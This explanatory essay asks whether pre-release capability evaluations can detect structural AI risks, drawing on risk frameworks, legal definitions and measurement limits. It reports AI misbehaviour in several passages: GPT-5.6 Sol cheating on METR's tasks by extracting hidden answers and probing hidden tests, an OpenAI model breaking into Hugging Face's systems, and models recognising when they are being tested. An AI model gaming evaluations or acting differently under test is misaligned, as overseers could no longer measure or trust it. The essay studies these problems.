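# Can evaluations detect AI capabilities that feed structural risks?

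## What is a structural risk, and what does a capability evaluation measure?

Companies that build advanced AI models test them before release. Capability evaluations test what a model can do when testers make a serious attempt to get its best performance, such as whether it can find exploitable flaws in software or guide a novice through work with a dangerous virus. In the study of AI policy, a structural risk is one that comes from how AI changes the incentives and surroundings of many people, firms and states, and that would largely remain even if any one of them behaved differently. It can arise without anyone intending harm or any system malfunctioning. An evaluation examines one model, usually over days or weeks, while a structural risk develops among many actors and may take years to show. Whether an evaluation can give useful warning of a structural risk depends on what each term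 covers, and both are less precise than they sound.

### Misuse, accident and structure

The political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) introduced the structural view in *Thinking About Risks From AI* as a correction to the usual division of AI risks into misuse and accidents. Misuse meant that a person used the technology unethically, for example by making fake video for political disruption. An accident meant that a system behaved in a way its makers did not intend, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and hits something. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that both categories cover only the last step of a causal chain, and so steer policy towards measures aimed at that step, such as ethics guidelines for engineers, limits on plainly dangerous tools, and punishment for culprits.

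Zwetsloot and Dafoe give the example of railways before the First World War. The European powers planned to move their armies by rail, and the interlocking schedules forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one well-known reading, that pressure helped turn a crisis into a general war, even though the states involved mostly thought they were defending themselves. No one misused the railways, and they worked as intended. Historians still argue over how much the railways mattered, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge, so the case is better used to illustrate the mechanism than to prove it.

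Zwetsloot and Dafoe propose a test that imagines a change in one agent's behaviour, such as a malicious user losing access or a careless engineer slowing down. If the chance of harm falls sharply, the misuse or accident view has identified the right thing to change. If the risk stays roughly where it was, because others in the same position would do much the same, the cause is structural. They compare this to an avalanche, where the steepness of the slope may explain more than whatever set the snow moving.

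Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) widened the test to cover AI systems in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper that Dafoe co-wrote. They call a harm structural if it arises from the interplay of several people, organisations or AI systems, and if no change to one person's behaviour, one system's alignment (its fit with what its developers intend) or one system's safety controls would have prevented it. They also require the cause to extend over a long enough period that people have, in principle, plenty of time to counteract it. This requirement separates structural risks from sudden mistakes, but it fits the railway example poorly because the statesmen of July 1914 had only days to respond to war plans that military staffs had developed over years.

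AI and the environment in which people compete influence each other. AI may reward size and so favour monopolies, make it more attractive to replace workers with machines, or make personal data easier to collect and sell. The security examples in the 2019 article concern nuclear deterrence and cyber conflict. The environment also shapes how people build and use AI, sometimes in cases that look like technical failure. In early 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian, and commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

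Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, adds a category for harmful feedback loops, in which the two directions reinforce each other. For example, rivalry pushes companies and states to deploy AI sooner, and early deployment can intensify the rivalry. He admits that it can be hard to sort such cases by which cause came first.

The Uber crash was an accident that also had structural causes, which shows a weakness in treating structural risk as a separate category. In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Clarke and Whittlestone (2022) conclude that structure is primarily a perspective that an analyst can take on any risk. On this view, it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural, but one can still ask how much incentives matter in a given case. A category of risks in which incentives matter most would have a vague boundary.

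The AI researcher Krueger (2023) goes further in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*. He thinks the large majority of existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or something comparably final) is structural in the way that climate change is. Almost nobody wants the outcome, but people will accept some extra danger to the world in return for a large gain to themselves. Rohin Shah, later first author on the DeepMind paper, objected that "structural" sounds to him as though nobody in particular did wrong, whereas people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Krueger granted the rhetorical point, but worried that talk of accidents makes it seem that more careful developers would be the whole solution.

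If nearly every harm has structural causes, a tester cannot work out what to look for from the label alone. The one-agent test is more useful because it allows for degrees. Arresting one gang ends most of that gang's fraud, while one firm's refusal to adopt AI barely affects wages across a profession. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts risks into misuse, malfunctions and "systemic risks" from widespread deployment, and warns that a risk may cut across these categories. The EU's AI Act also uses "systemic risk", but as a legal term with its own scope.

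### From threat model to decision

Shah and colleagues describe capability evaluations as part of their defence against misuse. The procedure is roughly as follows, with a cyberattack as the example.

1. Analysts write a threat model, which is a concrete and plausible account of how someone could cause severe harm with the AI model: who the attacker is, what the attacker lacks, and which ability of the model would supply it. A criminal group without expert hackers might want help breaking into the controls of a power network.
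2. They choose tasks that stand in for the dangerous act, since nobody can safely try the act itself. The model might have to find and exploit flaws in practice software on an isolated machine.
3. Testers work on elicitation: they look for the prompts, tools and extra training that bring out the model's full ability.
4. They score the attempts, for instance by the share of tasks that the model completes.
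5. They compare the score with a capability threshold. This is a level of ability, set in advance, at which the harm becomes a real possibility, and the developer has to translate it into a number on these particular tasks.
6. The developer decides. Below the threshold it can argue that the model is unable to cause the harm and needs no special protection. Above it, the developer has to secure the model against theft, train it to refuse harmful requests, and restrict or monitor access, and then let a "red team" of friendly attackers try to get past the protections.

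Evaluation results depend a good deal on elicitation, the techniques testers use to bring out a model's abilities. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates competence, the possession of an ability, from performance, its successful display. Testers observe only performance, so when a model fails, it may lack the ability or the testers may have missed the technique that would have brought it out. Shah and colleagues worry that outsiders could discover such a technique after release, suddenly giving users everywhere abilities that no safety test had covered.

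For structural risks, the problem starts earlier, with the threat model. In this procedure the threat model describes an attacker, but a structural risk need not have one. An analyst can still write down a chain of events (cheap machine-written text, overworked editors, readers who stop believing what they read), but most of its links are decisions by people who take no part in the test. Shah and colleagues say that assessing whether a model is misaligned requires examining only the model on the inputs in question, whereas assessing misuse, mistakes and structural risks also requires examining the setting in which people deploy it. They leave structural risks out of scope because, they say, each often needs its own approach and many call for new norms or institutions, which an AI developer is badly placed to create.

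### Capability, propensity and uplift

Propensity is what a model tends to do, as distinct from what it can do. A model may be perfectly able to flatter its users and seldom do so. The difference shows up in the mathematics of measurement. Item response theory, a family of models long used to score exams, relates the probability of success on a task to the gap between the test-taker's ability θ and the task's difficulty b. In its simplest form,

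$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}$$

so more ability always helps. Tendencies do not behave like that. Too little caution ruins some tasks and too much ruins others. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) extends the theory to handle this, with a standard capability model as a special case, and complains that most existing indicators of propensity are mere averages of some bias. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) builds on the extension. Its method uses instructions to push a model along a scale from −3 to +3 on a trait such as risk aversion, and scores the answers against an interval with a lower and an upper bound. Propensity could matter a great deal for structural risk, since a slight default tendency can reach millions of people without any of them asking for it.

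Uplift is how much better people do a task with the model than with the resources they had before. Measuring it requires comparing people's performance in both conditions, so a test of the model alone can't measure it. For example, a model that recites a laboratory protocol without error gives little uplift to someone who already has the manual, while a less accurate model may give a lot to someone with no other resources.

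### Three levels of evaluation

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) sorts evaluations into three layers according to what they examine. The first covers the AI system and its technical parts, the second covers people interacting with it, and the third covers the society, economy and natural environment around it. The scheme borrows from safety engineering, where engineers learned that checking each component separately does not make a complex system safe if people and software can interact in many ways.

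Weidinger and colleagues illustrate the layers with misinformation. At the model level, testers measure how often the model makes false statements. At the human level, researchers study whether readers believe those statements, which depends on who the readers are, where they encounter the text and whether the application clearly labels machine-made content. One set of studies they cite found that users believed false stories more readily as video than as text. At the societal level, the concern is damage to public knowledge or to trust in shared media, which also depends on what people expect of information that others share and on whether institutions exist to check facts. An error-prone model could therefore do less damage where those institutions are strong than a more accurate model could where readers check nothing.

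Researchers can work on all the layers at once. Findings at one layer sometimes suggest what may happen at another. For example, a system that serves some groups of users worse than others may also affect society unequally. But some effects appear only at scale. If most writers rely on the same few systems, their work may grow more alike, even though each piece is fine when read alone. Some harms are also too slight to detect in individual users and show up only across a population. Weidinger and colleagues therefore consider capability testing necessary but not sufficient. They gathered the safety evaluations of generative AI they knew of in October 2023 and found that most examined the model, while few studied users or society. They suspected that part of this imbalance came from developers' launch announcements, which mainly reported capability tests.

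Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) used the scheme in *Whose Risks Count?* to sort 9,001 recorded AI incidents partly by the layer at which the harm arose, with language models as coders. Two models independently coded a sample of the incidents, and they agreed less about the layer (0.73 to 0.80 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance) than about the type of harm (0.88 to 0.90). This fits Weidinger and colleagues' own caution that the layers have no sharp boundaries.

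In one of the incidents, changes to Google's search algorithms in November 2024 cut traffic to independent Turkish media outlets by 60 to 80 percent. Looking at the wider system can reveal this kind of harm even if no single search result is false or offensive. Companies rarely warn of such harms in their securities filings. Among the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues could match to filings from before and after the event, companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67 percent of system failures but only 2 percent of harms to the information ecosystem, democratic processes or the distribution of power.

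### Ability, contribution and aggregate effect

A capability evaluation directly tests whether a model has an ability, within the limits of elicitation. Readers can easily mistake its result for evidence that the ability could contribute to a harm, or of what deployment will do in aggregate. Establishing that the ability could contribute to a harm takes a causal account of how the harm would come about, and evidence of what people manage to do with and without the model. The aggregate effect of deployment depends on how many people use such systems, what they would have done otherwise, and how competitors, institutions and bystanders respond.

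The size of a model's effect on society may not match the strength of its abilities. A model may write false news that fools readers in an experiment, yet have almost no total effect on public belief because few people see the stories or because editors adapt. Or a model with ordinary abilities may change a labour market because it is cheap and every firm in the industry fears being the last to adopt it. An engineer in 1910 could have measured a locomotive's speed and pulling power exactly and learned that fast mobilisation by rail was possible. But the engineer would have had to study the general staffs to learn how the railways would affect a diplomatic crisis.

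## Which of these capabilities do developers and regulators test for?

Before anyone runs a capability evaluation, someone has to decide which capabilities are worth testing. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company behind ChatGPT wrote down its rules for deciding. It promises to measure a short list of "tracked" capabilities before each major release, and to have safeguards ready for when a model crosses a threshold. The list has three entries: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. A capability joins the list if the risk it creates meets all five of these criteria:

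- **Plausible.** Analysts can trace a causal path from the capability to a severe harm.
- **Measurable.** OpenAI can build or adopt tests of capabilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe.** The harm would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
- **Net new.** Nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost or with that kind of attacker, using the tools that existed without frontier AI. OpenAI gives 2021 as an example of the baseline.
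- **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People feel the harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because no feasible measure would remedy it.

OpenAI plans its safeguards around two main sources of harm, malicious users and misaligned models, but a structural risk can arise without either. However, OpenAI's criteria mention an attacker only in passing, so a slow harm with no culprit could in principle still qualify.

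### How slow harms fare against the criteria

AI could cause harms that build up over years. For example, AI models might take over much of the work of bookkeepers and claims handlers, who would lose income faster than they found new jobs. Machine-written text might also become so cheap to produce and so common that people stop trusting what they read, even when it is true.

Both are plausible in OpenAI's sense. Their causal paths depend on the decisions of employers, editors and readers, but the criterion doesn't exclude that.

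Measurability is harder. A tester can give a model a year's invoices and count the errors in the accounts it produces. That score would closely track the potential for job losses only if it mattered more than what the model costs to run, who pays for its mistakes, and whether cheaper bookkeeping leads businesses to buy more of it. Biological tests have a similar gap, since a model may answer questions about laboratory work well and still fail to help a novice complete it. OpenAI can back up its automated biological tests with what it calls deep dives, which include laboratory studies, but no laboratory study can reproduce a labour market before a model is released. With public debate, it isn't even clear what to test, because the harm in the example comes from the quantity of text, and each piece might be harmless.

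Job losses could be severe enough to qualify. If two million people each lost $50,000 a year for two years, they would lose $200 billion in total. OpenAI might not count this as economic damage, because their former employers would save much of the same money and customers might pay lower prices. The framework has no rule for subtracting gains from losses. Damage to public debate is less likely to qualify, because it has no agreed dollar value and few deaths could be attributed to it.

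Machines displaced workers and people spread propaganda long before 2021, which counts against both harms under OpenAI's "net new" criterion. But the wording allows for a familiar outcome at a new scale or cost, so the criterion needn't exclude either harm.

The last criterion probably excludes both harms. Neither is instantaneous, and both have remedies that governments already use or could use, such as unemployment insurance and retraining for the first and support for trusted news sources for the second. Other structural risks will usually fail this criterion too, because Shah and colleagues count a harm as structural only if people have, in principle, plenty of time to counteract its cause. The exception would be a harm like climate change, which everyone could see coming but nobody had sufficient reason to stop. A remedy for such a harm may exist but not be feasible, and OpenAI doesn't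 say how it would treat that case.

A reasonable argument for the criterion is that testing before release is most valuable when there will be no later chance to correct a harm, so a company with limited staff should focus its effort there. If a harm takes ten years to develop, statisticians and legislators can watch it happen. But it may become harder to reverse while they watch. By the time the employment figures are clear, firms may have closed their training schemes for junior staff, and the people who could have run them may have left. Each release might also add so little to a slow harm that no single release decision looks important. A fixed baseline such as 2021 helps because small steps add up when measured against it, but OpenAI applies it only to risks that have passed the other criteria.

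Some structural effects are on the list alongside more conventional dangers. OpenAI says it worries about highly capable cyber models because automation could upset the balance between attackers and defenders. This concern is about a whole environment, and it resembles the security examples Zwetsloot and Dafoe used to introduce structural risk. OpenAI also tracks self-improvement because AI research could accelerate too fast, and become too hard to follow, for its oversight to keep up, even if no one intends harm. But both capabilities could also cause harm through an attacker or an uncontrolled system, and the tests are built around those scenarios.

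### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI tracked persuasion as a category in the first version of the framework, published in December 2023, but removed it in the April 2025 version. It said that many of the challenges need solutions "at a systemic or societal level" and that the risks do not fit its criteria, in particular its definition of severe harm.

OpenAI didn't move persuasion to its second list either. This list holds "research categories", which are capabilities that might contribute to severe harm but do not yet meet the criteria. OpenAI promises to develop threat models and better tests for them. The list covers long-range autonomy, autonomous replication, deliberate underperformance in tests (sandbagging), the undermining of safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons. Persuasion might seem to fit here, since one objection to tracking it is that the threat is hard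 to specify.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company instead handles persuasion through its Model Spec (its published rules for how models should behave), restrictions on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse, including covert influence operations. The company also says it will continue to study its models' persuasive and relational capabilities, and points to its work on technical standards and state laws for labelling where digital content comes from.

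These measures mainly target people who break the rules. They do less to address a model that shifts opinion slightly in millions of ordinary conversations, where no user is running a campaign. A ban on manipulating political views would cover some of that if OpenAI could detect the manipulation, which requires some kind of measurement.

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that OpenAI was downgrading and excluding key areas of risk, and put the change under the heading "Persuaded to Not Worry About It". He acknowledged that some of his criticisms of OpenAI applied to other laboratories as well. The objection has force against one part of OpenAI's reasoning. If a risk needs a response from society, it follows that OpenAI can't solve it alone. It doesn't follow that OpenAI should stop reporting how persuasive its models are, because legislators and election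 officials would need that information to respond. OpenAI's other reason is harder to dismiss. A threshold of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars is very high, and critics would have to show how a persuasive model could reach it, or argue for a different threshold. (What experiments have found about the persuasiveness of AI is the subject of a later section.)

The choice of categories also affects what outsiders learn at each launch. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document for a family of three models, reported that the company was treating all three as "High" in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, and that none had reached that level in self-improvement. There is no corresponding level for persuasion.

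### The rewrite announced in August 2026

OpenAI's categories may change again. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In early August, OpenAI concluded that another model, Astra, might have reached "Critical", the framework's highest level of cyber capability. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting the framework. OpenAI put it more mildly that day in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), writing that it "will evolve" the document to bring together its safeguards across training and deployment.

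OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of its April 2025 framework by early December, although it wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which gave Astra a definite Critical rating on 1 September, still linked to the April 2025 version. The company was still using the Critical rating in November, when it released a specialised model for security researchers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

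OpenAI's publications since August suggest a move towards tighter control of individual models. The August announcement covers monitoring what models do, aligning them with their developers' intentions, and securing the computers on which they run, but it does not cover persuasion or employment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from 18 November, describes layers of protection, new "safety cases", and a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees and then to release. These measures are a sensible response to a model that broke into another company, but they do not widen the range of harms for which OpenAI tests.

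A more radical idea came on 30 November, in a policy essay that The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) summarised. OpenAI now considers perplexity the most promising basis for capability thresholds, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of $N$ tokens (words or fragments of words), to each of which the model gave probability $p_i$ after reading what came before, it is

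$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i\right)$$

so a lower value means better prediction. OpenAI calls it the closest thing it has to a measure of a model's IQ. A threshold of this sort wouldn't depend on anyone having listed the right dangers beforehand, which could help with harms that lack a clear threat model. But it would carry no information about which harm to expect. OpenAI says that the criteria for passing the first such threshold should focus on whether people can still monitor the models, so here too the concern is control.

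In the same essay, OpenAI says that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards, and that its pause in training and evaluation in September set it back against competitors. It wants shared standards so that caution does not put a company at a disadvantage. This competitive pressure is a structural risk in the sense of the previous section, and it affects the tests themselves. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them. It must rigorously confirm the facts, announce the change, judge that overall risk will not rise meaningfully, and stay more protective than the rival. OpenAI added the last condition expressly to avoid a race to the bottom. Still, a series of companies each following such a rule could end up with weaker protection than any of them would have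 chosen alone.

### Legal definitions of large-scale harm

Companies no longer choose their categories entirely for themselves. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the requirements of California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act. When it published the new document in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks.

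The newer document uses "systemic risk" to cover both the Californian and the European concepts. OpenAI defines it as foreseeable and material risks of severe harm, including the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or to $1 billion in property damage or losses "arising from a single incident". In money, that is less than a hundredth of the harm that the Preparedness Framework requires. For structural risk, however, the number of dollars matters less than the words "single incident". Suppose that AI use leads to many separate harms of sizes $h_1, h_2, \ldots, h_n$. The rule compares the largest of them with the threshold $H$, whereas the damage to society depends on their sum:

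$$\max_i h_i > H \qquad \text{as against} \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i > H$$

Twenty thousand unconnected frauds of $100,000 each would cost $2 billion, twice the $1 billion threshold, though each fraud would be only a ten-thousandth of it. Layoffs at thousands of firms could add up in the same way. OpenAI's definition begins with "including", so it does not strictly limit systemic risk to single incidents, but it gives numbers only for single incidents.

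The phrase "catastrophic risk" comes from California's Act, which defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or evading the control of its developer or user. It also qualifies if the model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. A structural risk would meet this definition only if it led to such an incident. Lost wages don't clearly count as property, and mass persuasion isn't among the listed kinds of conduct.

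The EU's definition is much wider. The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "society as a whole". It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths and doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident, so both job losses and the decay of public debate could qualify.

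The phrase "high-impact capabilities" ties the EU's term "systemic risk" to the most advanced models. If a cheap, ordinary model changed an industry, lawyers could argue that the harm came from price and competition, and so was not specific to any high-impact capability. This is one reason not to treat "systemic risk" as a synonym for structural risk.

The code of practice turns the definition into procedures for companies that sign it. They must always assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for others, using the Act's wider list of public harms as a guide. A company that took this duty seriously could decide to assess effects on labour markets or the concentration of power. OpenAI describes a structured process for identifying risks, drawing on outside experts and government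 bodies, that led it to the same four categories. It may have considered others and rejected them, but the public document does not discuss any.

### Manipulation, with and without a threshold

The code has in effect brought persuasion back into OpenAI's safety documents as "harmful manipulation". OpenAI describes this as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, including influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion or undermine democratic processes. For weapons, cyber offence and loss of control, the company estimates the probability and severity of harm and sets out three tiers of capability, with examples, but it sets out no tiers for manipulation. OpenAI says it is still in the early stages of developing an approach, and that many of these risks are best addressed by measures such as monitoring after release "rather than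 model evaluations before deployment".

That view is persuasive for influence operations, because a campaign that uses a model to write thousands of posts leaves traces, such as linked accounts and repeated instructions, which an investigator can find and a pre-release test cannot. Monitoring by the developer also misses things, however. OpenAI can see what people do with its products, but it can't see most of what happens to the text afterwards, or what people do with a rival's model.

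The novelty of the subject is a less convincing reason. OpenAI calls manipulation a nascent area, but it tracked persuasion from 2023 to 2025. It also published its tiers for loss of control even though it describes them, apart from those for self-improvement, as exploratory and likely to change.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025 as a capability with its own threshold. A model reaches the threshold if it could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in identified high-stakes contexts, over the course of their interactions with it, to an extent that could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm at severe scale. This at least commits the company to looking for the ability before release. But much of the threshold concerns consequences, and testing whether a conversation changes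 someone's mind doesn't measure those. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was closer to OpenAI. The October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it has since rewritten, set thresholds for weapons and for autonomous AI research but left out persuasion because it considered the capability not yet well enough understood.

A persuasive model could cross a threshold at one company, while another company might have no threshold for persuasion. This difference reflects the companies' judgments about where tests are useful and is weak evidence of how persuasive their models are.

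### What public benchmarks cover

The gaps in companies' own categories would matter less if outside researchers were testing for the missing capabilities. Much outside testing uses benchmarks, which are published sets of questions or tasks with a scoring method. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) checked how well widely used benchmarks match the EU's code of practice, which lists model capabilities and propensities that may contribute to systemic risk. It validated a language model's judgments, then used the model to sort about 195,000 benchmark questions by the items on that list.

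On average, more than half of the relevant questions concerned the tendency to hallucinate, or state falsehoods as fact. The study found no questions on evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. Regulators had already named these abilities, which fit the usual threat model of a single dangerous system far better than job losses do.

The count leaves out the private tests that developers run before a release, some of which address exactly these abilities. A large number of questions also doesn't mean that a subject is well tested, since a thousand easy factual questions may reveal less than one difficult task that takes a model several days. But question-and-answer benchmarks are easy to build and score, which favours subjects where each question has a right answer over open questions such as whether a labour market can absorb a new technology.

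## How reliably does a test show that a capability is present or absent?

Passing a test shows that a model has the capability, at least under the conditions of the test, but failing shows only that this attempt did not bring the capability out. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* cites a philosophical definition on which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task when it "tried". On this definition, a model may fail at something it can do because it did not, in the relevant sense, try.

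Two error rates determine how much a result is worth. Let $g$ be the chance that a model without the ability passes anyway, by luck or by a shortcut, and let $s$ be the chance that a model with the ability fails. If the tester starts with a probability $p$ that the model has the ability, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{able}\mid\text{pass})=\frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s)+(1-p)g}, \qquad P(\text{able}\mid\text{fail})=\frac{ps}{ps+(1-p)(1-g)}$$

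Suppose a hacking task is so hard that models without the skill pass only 1 percent of the time, and a hasty tester misses the skill in 40 percent of the models that have it. If the tester starts with a 50 percent probability that a model has the skill, a pass raises it to 98 percent, while a fail lowers it only to 29 percent. This asymmetry depends on the error rates. On an easy quiz whose answers are all over the internet, a fail would change the probability much more than a pass.

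### Lower bounds without upper bounds

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that a successful test sets a lower bound on what a model can do, but that no test sets an upper bound. In their best example, from computer security, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5 percent of the buffer overflows (a common kind of memory error) in the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark. The Naptime project then gave the same model a new scaffold, the software that supplies a model with tools and organises its work. With it, the model exploited 71 percent on the first attempt and all of them when given several attempts.

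Barnett and Thiergart accept that testers could in principle assess whether people can misuse an existing model. Testers would need to be better than attackers at finding dangerous uses, perhaps because they have a version of the model without safety training. They would lose much of that advantage if someone stole or published the model's weights, the numbers that make it up.

Forecasting dangerous abilities is even harder. Developers look for precursors, weaker abilities that they expect to appear first. But a dangerous ability could arrive between two rounds of testing, or at the same time as its precursor if a single improvement in training produced both. Barnett and Thiergart also doubt that testers can assess a model that acts on its own against its developers' wishes, since it might use abilities that no human had managed to bring out. Testers will also miss any danger they didn't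 think to look for.

No number of failed attempts proves that a model lacks an ability, but developers rarely need proof. If five teams each had an independent 40 percent chance of missing an ability, all five would miss it only about 1 percent of the time. Real teams, however, read the same papers and use similar tools, so their misses are not independent, and the chance that all five miss it is higher. None of them can test with a technique that nobody has invented yet, and Naptime's scaffold was once such a technique.

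### Ruling a danger out

OpenAI adopts part of this view in its Frontier Governance Framework. It treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use, because scaffolds and elicitation keep improving. But it also says that failing some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, while passing them does not establish that it has.

The two statements are compatible because the tests are easier than the harmful act. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) discuss HonestCyberEval, a test that gives the model the segments of code containing the planted flaws. A model that clearly fails with so much help is unlikely to find and exploit a flaw in real software, but success shows only that a model can do the simplified task. Mougan and colleagues therefore suggest starting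 with cheap, simplified tests and moving to more expensive, realistic ones if the model passes or the result is unclear.

This works only if testers also make a serious effort on the easy version. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence that they had. That is a cautious rule for switching on safeguards, but it means an announced crossing sometimes reflects the company's uncertainty rather than direct evidence of the capability.

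### Sources of error

Weak elicitation also affects the newest models. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle environments. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on it with the benchmark's neutral software and 99.9 percent with a specialised software layer that rival developers cannot use. Which score matters depends on the software users will have. Customers also add tools after release. A model that fails an accounting task because it cannot open the ledger may succeed once a firm gives it access.

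Contamination, by contrast, makes a test too easy to pass. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, point out that developers train on so much of the internet that a model may already have seen test questions that were meant to be new to it. If 30 percent of incapable models passed for this reason in the hacking example, a pass would raise the tester's probability that a model has the capability to only 67 percent.

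A test is saturated when models score close to the maximum. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and 100 percent on ExploitBench. Such scores are good evidence that the model has the ability, but they can't show how far it extends beyond the test or whether the next model has more of it.

Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently than they would in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that this has become more common. OpenAI found more signs of it in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to a passage that thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

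### How long a task can GPT-5.6 Sol complete?

A measurement from June 2026 shows how far a result can depend on the tester's decisions. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, is best known for its "time horizon". *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines the 50 percent time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes half the time. Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, describes the calculation in three steps. Researchers time human experts on a range of tasks, estimate how the model's chance of success changes with the human time, and find the task length at which that chance is 50 percent. The curve resembles the item response formula given earlier, with the logarithm of the human time $t$ as the difficulty and the logarithm of the horizon $h$ as the ability:

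$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log h-\log t)}}=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

The parameter $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. By cheating it means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task the model packed code into its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The estimated horizon depends on what METR does with such attempts:

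| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50 percent time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given; beyond the suite's reliable range |

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can make a capable model look incapable, because the model might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as a success gives the model the same credit for finding the answer key as for solving the problem. Discarding it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The upper end of METR's interval for the model's time horizon is more than five working years, extrapolated from tasks of a day or less. METR had put the horizon of an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 2 hours 42 minutes,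 with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes.

The time horizon is meant to measure capability, but here it depended heavily on the model's tendency to cheat. METR believes the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can also change how often a model cheats. METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models and would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. This judgment is reasonable, but a good part of the evidence came from OpenAI, the model's developer. OpenAI's legal and communications staff also had to approve METR's post. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, and it warns readers not to treat the exercise as formal oversight.

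Part of the difficulty was that METR had few long tasks. In its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), METR noted that most tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less. In November, it published new results in a post whose title describes the relevant abilities as improving rapidly and "getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review, says the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one of these, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Longer tasks extend the range of ability a test can measure, but people have to score the tasks whose answers software can't check.

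### What a score is supposed to mean

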